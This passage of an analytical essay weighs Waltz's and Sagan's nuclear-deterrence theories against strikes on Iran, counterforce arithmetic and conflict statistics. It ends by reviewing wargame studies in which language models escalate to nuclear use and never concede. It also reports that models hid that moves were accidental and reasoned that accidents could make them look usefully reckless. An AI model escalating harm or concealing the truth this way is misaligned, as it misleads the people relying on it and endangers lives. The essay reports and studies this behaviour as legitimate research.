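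North Korea's conventional threat therefore protected it through its most exposed years. It has since tested five more devices and built about 60 warheads. It has also put missiles on trucks, and its newer ones burn solid fuel, so crews don't have to stop to fuel them where a satellite might see. A September 2022 law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. South Korea plans to strike the North's missiles if it sees a launch coming, and to target the North's leaders.

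Waltz could point out that nobody has attacked North Korea since it acquired the bomb, but Sagan could reply that the country's nuclear law suggests Kim Jong Un protects himself against a strike on his headquarters by making it easier to launch nuclear weapons by mistake.

### When governments attack

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 of attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most occurred during wars already under way, as with the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. Attacks that governments planned and then dropped are just as useful as evidence. Egypt considered attacking Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant.

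A 2010 statistical study of such cases by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they had fought the other country before and when its government was highly authoritarian. For example, Israel left Algeria's reactors alone, although Algeria was unfriendly and may have wanted a bomb, because the two had never fought a major war against each other. All the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons hit authoritarian ones.

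Iraq and Syria each had one plant whose loss would stop the programme, whereas Fuhrmann listed six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy. Iran could also retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Fuhrmann thought these obstacles made a successful strike on Iran much less likely, though he did not rule out an attempt.

### Waltz's case for an Iranian bomb

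In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, one of his last articles, Waltz (2012) argued that an Iranian weapon was probably the best way for the crisis over Iran's nuclear program to end. In his view, Israel's nuclear monopoly had kept the Middle East unstable for decades, because each raid that preserved it gave Israel's enemies another reason to want the bomb. Once Iran had the bomb, he expected Israel and Iran to deter each other, even if Iran's arsenal was small.

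Waltz thought the men who ruled Iran were "perfectly sane ayatollahs" who wanted to survive. As evidence, he noted that they had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz that year but had left it open. He argued that they wouldn't give a bomb to terrorists, because they couldn't control how it was used and would probably be found out. He also didn't expect Iran's neighbours to build their own bombs, since Israel's had been a much greater threat to the Arab states and hadn't started an arms race.

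Waltz was most perceptive about a compromise that many people then favoured, in which Iran would stop just short of a weapon but keep a "breakout capability", the means to build one quickly. He doubted that this would protect Iran. Even if Washington accepted the arrangement, Israel would fear a "virtual" weapon less than a real one and would keep trying to wreck the programme.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official responsible for the Middle East, replied that a nuclear Iran would sponsor more terrorism and that a crisis might end in a nuclear exchange. In *Iran and the Bomb*, Kahl and Waltz (2012) agreed more on the facts than on the conclusion, because Waltz accepted that stability might come with more low-level conflict. Waltz had been less careful in his original article, where he cited India and Pakistan as countries that grew more cautious after going nuclear. That claim is hard to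 reconcile with the Kargil war.

Sagan had made the opposite case in *How to Keep the Bomb From Iran* (2006). He too thought that Iran wanted the bomb mainly for security, but he worried about who would hold it, because the Revolutionary Guards, who protected nuclear sites, also dealt with militant groups abroad. He also worried that Iran might use its arsenal as a shield for aggression, as he thought Pakistan had. He wanted Washington to reduce Iran's fear of attack in return for limits on the programme, and did not advocate bombing.

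### June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. A ceasefire took effect two days later. Reuters reports in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that the twelve days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one, at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

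Inspectors also cannot account for Iran's most dangerous material. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. This could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but have not seen it since June 2025. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 he believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests gaps in its own knowledge.

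On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and bombed the Revolutionary Guards' command posts, air defences, airfields and missile sites. They also hit nuclear sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies around the Gulf, and this time it did block the Strait of Hormuz. Its response is consistent with Waltz's view that its leaders were rational, because in 2012 they had been trying to avoid an American attack, and by March 2026 that attack had already happened.

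President Trump listed four aims on 2 March: destroying Iran's missiles and missile factories, destroying its navy, stopping it from arming militias abroad, and ensuring it could never get a nuclear weapon. The White House collected a month of such statements in *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026). The aims varied between statements, although the title calls them unchanging. Secretary of State Marco Rubio named missiles and the navy on 2 March and had added the air force by the end of the month. Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had also called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

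Rubio said the United States was destroying Iran's conventional forces so that Iran could "never hide behind" them to acquire a nuclear weapon. North Korea's artillery had given it that kind of cover in 1994. American and Israeli officials called the war pre-emptive, but Rubio's argument was preventive, because it concerned what a stronger Iran might do later.

Fighting resumed on 8 July despite a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. Two weeks later Trump said that the United States would bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the enrichment plant at Natanz. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) that he had said a year earlier that Iran's nuclear facilities had been "obliterated". Iran had begun digging there after saboteurs blew up a workshop at Natanz in 2020, so attacks had driven part of the programme underground, as Braut-Hegghammer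 warned they might. In late November Trump again named the mountain as a target but said that a deal was still possible.

In *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Stephen N R finds no verified evidence that it has. However, Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior official, said in November that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 per cent for propulsion. Iran says it will keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war ends for good. It could be hiding either a rush to build a weapon or a ruined programme.

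### Which theory does the war support?

Waltz's warning about breakout capability has held up well. Iran had enough material for several bombs but had not built one, and its enemies attacked it twice. The countries that have lost nuclear plants to bombing had no nuclear weapons at the time, while North Korea, which built them, has kept its plants.

That record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Caution about Korea predates the North's bomb, so the bomb can't explain all of it. Nuclear-armed countries have also been attacked. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, and Iran has fired hundreds of missiles at Israel since 2024. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones hidden in trucks to hit Russian long-range bombers at their bases, and American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten. None of this contradicts Waltz's narrower claim that nobody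 would launch a preventive war to disarm a nuclear state.

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 were the kind of preventive war that Sagan had warned about. But elected politicians ordered them, as they had the earlier raids, so the attacks fit his prediction better than his explanation.

Waltz's and Sagan's theories are more compatible than either man acknowledged. If a few bombs would make Iran safe from attack, as Waltz believed, then anyone who might want to attack Iran has to do so before it has them. The case for striking early is therefore stronger if nuclear weapons deter attack more completely.

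The earlier condition for when more nuclear states would be better did not count deaths from preventive war. In the invented example for South Asia, the bomb saved 700 lives a year by making wars smaller. If getting the bomb had carried a 30 per cent chance of a preventive war that killed 20,000 people, the expected toll would be 6,000 lives. Deterrence would take almost nine years to save that many, before counting any risk of nuclear war. Waltz considered preventive attack unlikely enough to leave out, but an attack on an authoritarian state with a powerful enemy no longer seems unlikely.

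Khamenei's death also bears on how a small arsenal would fare in its first years. If Iran had had nuclear weapons and he alone could have ordered their launch, the opening strikes might have disabled the whole force, however well the warheads were hidden. Iran's missile units did fire back, because the armed forces had planned to fight in scattered groups without central direction. A nuclear force organized this way could probably have retaliated too, but many officers would have been free to start a nuclear war while their leader was dead and their communications were failing.

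### Should American allies build their own?

Doubts about American protection have led some people to propose nuclear weapons for countries that have long relied on it. In *Why South Korea Should Go Nuclear*, published at the end of 2024, Robert Kelly and Min-hyung Kim argued that Washington's promise to defend Seoul had become less credible now that North Korean missiles could reach American cities. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should pursue the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones. Later that year Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond went further in *America's Allies Should Go Nuclear*, proposing that the United States encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to build arsenals. They considered these countries stable and responsible enough to strengthen the international order. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker had studied a similar idea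 of selective spread in 1982.

Opponents reply that exceptions for allies would wreck the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Germany or Japan could leave with three months' notice, but other governments would then ask why they should stay. If Pauly is right that the treaty and American guarantees have kept the number of nuclear states low, wrecking the treaty could raise that number substantially. Waltz would have been less worried, since he thought most countries stay non-nuclear because they feel safe.

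Timing may be the harder problem. A German or South Korean force would take years to become survivable, and until then Russia or North Korea would have a reason to attack it. Only the United States could protect it in the meantime, and the case for building it rests on doubt that the United States would. Nobody has bombed a democracy's nuclear programme since 1941, which is somewhat reassuring. Britain and France built their bombs partly because they doubted they could always rely on Washington, and the Soviet Union attacked neither programme.

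### Silos and accurate missiles

Once a state has its weapons, the danger becomes that an enemy will find many small targets rather than attack a few large plants. Lieber and Press, who doubt that a few weapons are enough to deter, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy had made concrete shelters less effective at protecting weapons, and that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide. Counterforce means aiming at an opponent's weapons and command system instead of its cities.

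The table uses their estimates for a single American warhead against a hardened silo. The last column shows what would happen to a force of ten silos if the attacker aimed two warheads at each silo, and each warhead hit or missed independently.

| Attacking missile | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Chance that at least one of ten silos survives |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based, 1985 | 54% | 91% |
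| Land-based, 2017 | 74% | 50% |
| Submarine-launched, 1985 | 9% | almost 100% |
| Submarine-launched, 2017 | 80% | 34% |

A 34 per cent chance of retaliation would still deter any attacker whose loss would be more than twice its gain. But a country with thousands of warheads could aim four of the 2017 submarine-launched warheads at each silo instead of two. That cuts the chance that any silo survives to 1.6 per cent, and the loss must then be about 62 times the gain to deter the attack. A regional rival with fifty warheads would have to use forty of them to do the same. Ten silos are therefore much safer from another small nuclear state than from the United States or Russia.

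### Finding missiles that move

A missile on a truck relies on the enemy not knowing where it is, so its safety depends on how old the enemy's information is when the warhead arrives. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of 20 kilometres' radius, and the attacker would need at least 44 warheads to cover it. If the delay falls to 10 minutes, five might be enough. The number of warheads needed rises with the square of the delay, so faster satellites, drones and image analysis make a large difference. Roads, bridges and mountains also limit where a heavy truck can go, which further helps the attacker.

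Mobile launchers have been hard to destroy in practice. In 1991 coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in fairly open country. The US Air Force's official survey of the war found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed any launchers rather than decoys or ordinary vehicles. Lieber and Press answer that sensors have improved enormously since then. That is true, but missing a launcher would be far more dangerous for an attacker facing nuclear missiles than it was for the coalition in 1991.

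### Would AI endanger small forces more than large ones?

Artificial intelligence could shorten the delay, because software can search images and radio signals much faster than people can. This might threaten small forces most. In an invented example, a country hides ten launchers among 10,000 similar trucks, and the enemy's software classifies each vehicle correctly 99 per cent of the time. The software has a 90 per cent chance of finding all ten launchers. If the country hides a hundred, the chance of finding them all falls to 37 per cent.

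The software would also mistake about a hundred ordinary trucks for launchers. A superpower could attack all 110 suspected launchers, but a country with fifty warheads could not. Two hundred convincing decoys would help the defender in the same way, by adding two hundred targets. AI-aided tracking is therefore most useful to an attacker that already has a large arsenal.

A large force loses some of its advantage if the software has learned to recognize a feature that every launcher shares, such as the pattern of its escort vehicles. One discovery could then expose a hundred launchers as easily as ten, just as the tap on the Okhotsk cable exposed a whole fleet. Countries that deploy their weapons in several ways are better protected than Britain, which would have no other nuclear weapons to rely on if an enemy learned to track its submarines.

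Researchers disagree about whether AI will help hiders or seekers more. Edward Geist, an analyst at RAND, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that hides, because it can flood an enemy's sensors with false signals and misleading patterns. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that using AI to find an opponent's weapons, cripple its command system or shoot down its missiles would face serious practical obstacles. An attacker would also have to trust software that it could never test against the real force. Waltz's doubt about what an attacker can know still applies, though a leader who trusts an AI system's high-confidence estimate may feel less doubt.

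Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if governments believe a sufficiently capable AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it. This would extend the danger of a new arsenal's early years to states that already have nuclear weapons, because even a survivable arsenal might not stay survivable for long.

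Governments can respond to counterforce threats by building more weapons. In 2021, civilian researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts. By 2025 China had roughly 600 warheads, nearly twice as many as five years earlier, and many analysts think worry about American counterforce was one reason. Waltz had cited China as a country content with a modest force.

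## 2009–2026: what the statistics of war show

India and Pakistan are one pair of rivals, and their history is too unusual to settle a general question. Since 2009, political scientists have therefore compared thousands of pairs of countries. They usually observe each pair, called a dyad, one year at a time, so two countries followed for ten years supply ten pair-years. For each pair-year, the researcher records whether the two states fought, how many of them had nuclear weapons, and other factors that affect the chance of conflict, such as distance, trade and alliances. A regression estimates how much nuclear weapons change the chance of conflict when the other factors stay the same.

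These studies distinguish wars, which conventionally involve at least 1,000 battle deaths, from militarized disputes. A dispute can be as small as a threat to use force, so disputes are far more common.

### Two studies from 2009

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found evidence for both sides. War was far less likely when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, but disputes and war were both more likely when only one had them. He also concluded that two nuclear states take more risks in small disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

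Bueno de Mesquita and Riker had assumed roughly this in 1982, when they placed all the danger in pairs where only one state had the bomb. Rauchhaus's figures implied that other pairs were about 2.7 million times more likely to go to war than pairs in which both states had it. *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 893,000 to 8,531,000.

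Comparing states with and without nuclear weapons ignores how long the nuclear states have had them. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, tested whether this experience matters, using several statistical models and some case studies. He found that a state that has recently acquired nuclear weapons is more likely to answer a military challenge with one of its own, and its opponents are more likely to answer its challenges, but that the effect reverses over time.

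Waltz expected governments to learn caution from nuclear weapons, and Horowitz's result suggests that they do, though only after a dangerous period of the kind Sagan feared. India fits this pattern less well, since its strikes on Pakistan became bolder from 2016, eighteen years after its tests. The effect of experience with nuclear weapons is also hard to separate from other differences between countries. The states with the longest experience are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which were all major powers already or became so.

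### Where the 2.7 million came from

The estimate of 2.7 million can't be right. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, counted 62 wars in Rauchhaus's data over 454,814 pair-years in which at least one state lacked nuclear weapons, or about one war per 7,300 pair-years. If pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, each pair would fight about once in 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe.

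The nuclear pairs had no wars in 805 pair-years. A regression of this kind estimates the factor by which nuclear weapons multiply the odds of war. When one group has no wars, the best-fitting factor is zero, which makes the other group's odds of war infinitely higher by comparison. Statisticians call this problem separation. A computer can't reach infinity, so it tries larger and larger ratios, each of which fits slightly better than the last, and stops when the improvement becomes negligible. The ratio it reports therefore depends almost entirely on where it stopped.

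In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller reran Rauchhaus's analysis with a method that can handle separation. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. They also found little sign of extra low-level conflict once they accounted for how often the two states had clashed before getting the bomb. In a blog post, they said that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect "by a factor of several million". They could find the error because the journal required Rauchhaus to deposit his data and code.

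A finding that war between nuclear states is "not significantly less likely" does not mean that it is just as likely. According to Steward, when Bell and Miller left out the Kargil war, they estimated that a pair of states without nuclear weapons was 1.6 times as likely to fight as a pair of nuclear states, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 30. When they counted Kargil, the estimate fell to 0.47, with an interval from 0.08 to 3. These results are compatible with nuclear weapons preventing 29 out of 30 wars and with their making war ten times more likely.

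A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. If the nuclear pairs had fought at the average rate of all other pairs, the expected number of wars in 805 pair-years would be 0.11, with a 90 per cent chance of none. The absence of war between nuclear states would therefore be likely even if nuclear weapons made no difference. If Kargil, which lasted only a few months, counts as a war, the rate becomes one in 805 pair-years, about nine times the average. Whether nuclear states appear unusually peaceful or unusually warlike thus depends on how that one conflict is classified.

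Bell and Miller's repair, a technique called Firth's method, introduces a bias of its own. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half an observation to each box of the table. The nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 pair-years, about 4.5 times the rate for the other pairs. (Beiser-McGrath rounds the rates first and gets six.) The correction makes nuclear pairs look more prone to war than the rest, although none of them fought. The bias may have been smaller in Bell and Miller's full model, which included other variables, but their result is weaker evidence against Waltz than it first appears.

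Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, showed that researchers can test for an effect without such a repair. The test most of them report fails under separation. For example, when a treatment perfectly predicts 500 successes and 500 failures, standard software reports no evidence of an effect. A likelihood ratio test, which compares how well models with and without the effect fit the data, still works. Applied to the raw counts from Rauchhaus's data, it gives a *p*-value of about 0.64, so chance alone could easily produce the difference.

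### Which pairs make a fair comparison?

A better comparison would help more than additional years of data. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that a regression on all pairs of countries gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. Most countries have no reason to fight each other, with or without nuclear weapons. The table gives Bailo and Goldsmith's counts for 1954 to 2010. The conflict score is zero in a year without a dispute and rises with the level of force and the number of deaths.

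| Nuclear states in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs of nuclear states have by far the most conflict on average, but the five most hostile of the 44 pairs account for more than four-fifths of the total, so generalizations about nuclear pairs mostly describe those five. India and Pakistan, with an average score of 3.54, account for more than a quarter of the total. Twenty-five pairs had no conflict at all.

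To make a fairer comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control. For each pair of states they studied, they built a weighted average of other pairs, none with two nuclear states, that had a similar history of conflict up to the time both states in the real pair were nuclear. The average's later record estimates what would have happened if the second state had not acquired nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, the weights were 56 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, 11 per cent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and a very small share for Chile and Argentina.

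Bailo and Goldsmith tested three rivalries. After 1990, the year from which they count Pakistan as a nuclear state, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped while the blend stayed about level, which fits the stability–instability paradox. China and India, which they count as a nuclear pair from 1988, had about as much conflict as their blend. North Korea and the United States had less conflict than their blend after 2006. Bailo and Goldsmith had expected the paradox to appear where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, as Pakistan does over Kashmir, but by that reasoning North Korea should also have become more aggressive. They concluded that the paradox has little support as a general theory, and suspected that scholars settled on India and Pakistan because the case seemed to fit.

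The warning is useful, but the comparisons behind it are weak. More than half of the imaginary India–Pakistan rivalry is drawn from Egypt and Israel, which made peace in 1979. The rebellion in Kashmir began in 1989, just before the date at which the method tests for the bomb's effect. The North Korean comparison covers only four years after 2006, and the Chinese–Indian one ends a decade before the deadly border clash of 2020. The score is also the same for any war with at least 1,000 deaths on each side, so it can't be used to tell whether the bomb made wars smaller, which is the benefit Ganguly claimed.

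The same complaint about mixing unlike pairs led to another revision. Bell and Miller's one clear finding had been that pairs with a single nuclear state had more low-level conflict, though not more war. They thought this was because nuclear states widen their interests and start disputes with countries they haven't fought before. If so, a nuclear Iran would be more likely to start disputes with new opponents in the Gulf than to challenge Israel or the United States.

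Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data using methods that allow for lasting differences between pairs of states, and found that the emboldening effect was not robust. He did find a robust deterrent effect, in that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear state. This supports Waltz's claim that the bomb protects its owner, but it doesn't restore Rauchhaus's result, because it covers disputes of all sizes and is little evidence about wars between two nuclear states.

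### Wars fought through others

Counting only direct clashes may miss much of the conflict between nuclear rivals. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict, in which states fight through others, for example by arming a rival's enemies. They found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. They think omitting it is part of the reason earlier studies disagreed.

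Waltz could accept this finding, since he expected great powers to go on fighting where little was at stake for them, but these wars mattered a great deal to the Vietnamese and the Afghans. If fear of nuclear war moves the fighting to other countries, the deaths there should count in judging whether more nuclear weapons make the world safer. It is not clear, though, that the bomb caused the shift, since the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have backed opposite sides in many civil wars anyway.

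### States that build the bomb are not a random sample

Governments build nuclear weapons because they expect trouble, whereas an experiment would assign the weapons at random. This can make the weapons look harmful even when they reduce the risk of war. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary pair of states has a 0.01 per cent chance of war each year and a pair of bitter rivals has a 1 per cent chance. If both rivals get the bomb and this cuts their risk to 0.2 per cent, it prevents four out of five of the wars expected between them. A researcher who compared them with ordinary pairs would still find them twenty times as likely to go to war.

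Other differences make nuclear weapons look better at preventing war than they are. Bell and Miller note that most nuclear states are far apart, and that a war between great powers would be ruinous even if it stayed conventional. Such states might have kept the peace without the bomb.

A further bias comes from leaving out countries that never completed their nuclear weapons programmes. Jung analysed conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that a state becomes a likely target of preventive attack, especially by nuclear-armed states, once it starts developing nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria lost their reactors to such attacks and so never entered the data as nuclear states. The group that did get the bomb therefore contains too many countries whose enemies were unwilling or unable to stop them. Counting wars only after a state gets its first weapon also leaves out any war fought to stop it from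 getting one.

One partial remedy is to compare the same states before and after they got the bomb. Steward did this for disputes between 1946 and 1992 and found that these states' disputes grew into wars about a third as often after they had nuclear weapons. This controls for fixed differences between countries, but not for changes over time. China's years without the bomb, for instance, include the Korean War and the upheaval after its revolution.

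### How much do 77 peaceful years prove?

None of these studies measures the risk of nuclear war itself, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that states have used nuclear weapons only in the Second World War, and that that war's relevance today is highly questionable. Still, the absence of nuclear war since then puts an upper limit on the risk.

The Soviet Union became the second nuclear state in 1949, 77 years ago. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is *r* and never changes, the chance of getting through all 77 years is (1 − *r*)^77. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

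*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%.

At 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out only yearly risks above about 3.8 per cent. A risk of 3.8 per cent would mean a nuclear war every 26 years on average.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Steward remarks that the evidence cannot distinguish a once-in-a-century event from one that happens every 10,000 years. That is nearly true. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after 77 years without such an event, put the odds at about 68 to 32 in favour of the lower rate, which is only a small shift.

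The assumption of constant risk matters too. There was one pair of nuclear states in 1949 and there are 36 now, so most of the peaceful years come from a world with fewer pairs. If the risk rises in proportion to the number of pairs, the roughly 1,700 pair-years since 1949 are consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 6 per cent today. If most of the danger lay in the early Cold War, today's risk could be much lower than the average.

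The limit also covers deliberate and accidental nuclear war together. Waltz and Sagan disagreed about both, and because the record contains neither, it can't show who was right about either one. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory therefore looked at other ways to estimate the risk, including case histories, expert judgement, models of complex systems, and engineering methods that multiply together the probabilities of each step towards disaster. All of these rely on judgements about how close past crises came to nuclear war.

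### Having the bomb and being able to retaliate

Waltz's claim was about weapons that can survive an attack, but nearly all the statistical studies record only whether a state had nuclear weapons. They count a country with one bomb at a known site the same as one with a fleet of nuclear-armed submarines. If they find no deterrent effect, Waltz can reply that they mixed secure forces with vulnerable ones. Sagan can respond to a positive finding by saying that the effect may not hold for new nuclear states, whose forces are the most likely to be vulnerable.

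A working paper by Kroenig and Trager (2015), *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, addresses the question more directly. They looked only at pairs of nuclear states between 1950 and 1992, a sample of 624 pair-years and 46 disputes. They called a pair stable if each state could reach the other's homeland with missiles or bombers. Stable pairs had disputes in 10 per cent of pair-years and unstable pairs in 4 per cent. After allowing for distance, trade and other factors, Kroenig and Trager estimated that stability made a dispute about ten times as likely, though the margins of error were very wide. The result held without the American–Soviet and Indian–Pakistani rivalries, so it doesn't come only from bitter enemies building better forces against each other.

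This is the pattern Snyder predicted in 1965. But stability here is measured by whether weapons can reach the enemy, not whether they can survive its first strike, so a bomber with enough range counts even if it sits on an open airfield. Kroenig and Trager also tried a stricter definition, under which a pair is unstable if one side has at least three-quarters of the warheads, and got a similar result. That definition treats a superpower and a state with a small, well-hidden arsenal as an unstable pair, although Waltz thought such an arsenal was enough to deter an attack.

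A proper test of Waltz's claim would divide pairs of nuclear states into those with survivable forces and those without, and count the wars in each group. There has been at most one such war, at Kargil in 1999, and nobody outside the Indian and Pakistani governments knows how much of either arsenal would have survived an attack at the time.

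## 2024–2026: how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

There have been too few real nuclear crises to settle the argument, but researchers can run many simulated ones. Since 2024, several have put large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in charge of imaginary rival countries. Waltz's theory depends on decision-makers who weigh the damage a war would do and won't risk losing their cities. If AI models would take that risk, the theory may not hold for governments that rely on their advice, let alone for AI agents that act on their own.

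### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models and told each one that its actions would have real consequences. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

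The game's instructions to the models seem to have contributed to this. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt the game with one small model from the French company Mistral. When they added fewer than fifty words asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before each move, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Other models may respond differently to these changes.

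*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) offers the best comparison between models and people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models then simulated such teams. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The two newer models were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon pick targets, but all three were also more willing to hold fire unless fired upon. These results don't prove that models are more aggressive than people, though later writers often cite the study as proof of this. The models also played much the same way whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so they were evidently not working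 out how such people would weigh a war.

### Twenty-one crises between three models

The most detailed experiment so far is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 and a much larger army. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

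On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced its own. It then secretly chose a move, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible moves formed a ladder from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each move a number that the models didn't see. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

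Time pressure changed how the models played. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. The median of the highest escalation rungs it reached rose from 175, moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with deadlines, winning two of six games against other models, compared with all six without them.

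Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher on the escalation ladder. That somewhat overstates how often a side fired a weapon, because the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats. Nuclear use also looks less common when counted by decision rather than by game. An appendix lists 28 turns, excluding the final turn of each game, on which a model chose 450 or higher, out of about 650 choices in the whole tournament. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's move with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing badly.

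Threats rarely made opponents back down. After 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above, opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. For actions at 450 or above on the escalation scale, the figure was 18 per cent, although the appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. With so few cases, the difference from 25 per cent could easily be due to chance. The 25 per cent would also be easier to interpret if it were compared with the rate at which opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

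Having nuclear weapons did little to make a model's threats credible. GPT-5.2 held 57 per cent of the nuclear power in open-ended games and still lost, because its opponents had learned that it would hold back. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would carry out their threats.

Payne treats these results as a failure of deterrence, but several of them fit Waltz's views. Waltz thought that a larger arsenal would bring little advantage and that nuclear threats were a poor way to make an opponent give something up. Most of Payne's 268 cases were attempts to do that in a fight that had already started. Waltz would find it much harder to explain why two nuclear powers so often went on to limited nuclear strikes. He expected nuclear weapons to teach caution to whoever held them, so he would also have trouble explaining the differences between models. In one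 scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini, with the same arsenals, reached threats against cities within 16 turns.

The accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, give Sagan's argument some support. After each one, Payne's program privately told the affected model that its move had been unintended and invited it to consider explaining this. No model ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. GPT-5.2 and Gemini wrote that an accident might usefully make them look reckless. These responses are evidence of a high *d* in the formula for accidental war, *r* × *d*. But Payne chose *r* himself, at 5 to 15 per cent for each nuclear-level move, far higher than anything in the historical record.

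### Eight models answer 151 questions

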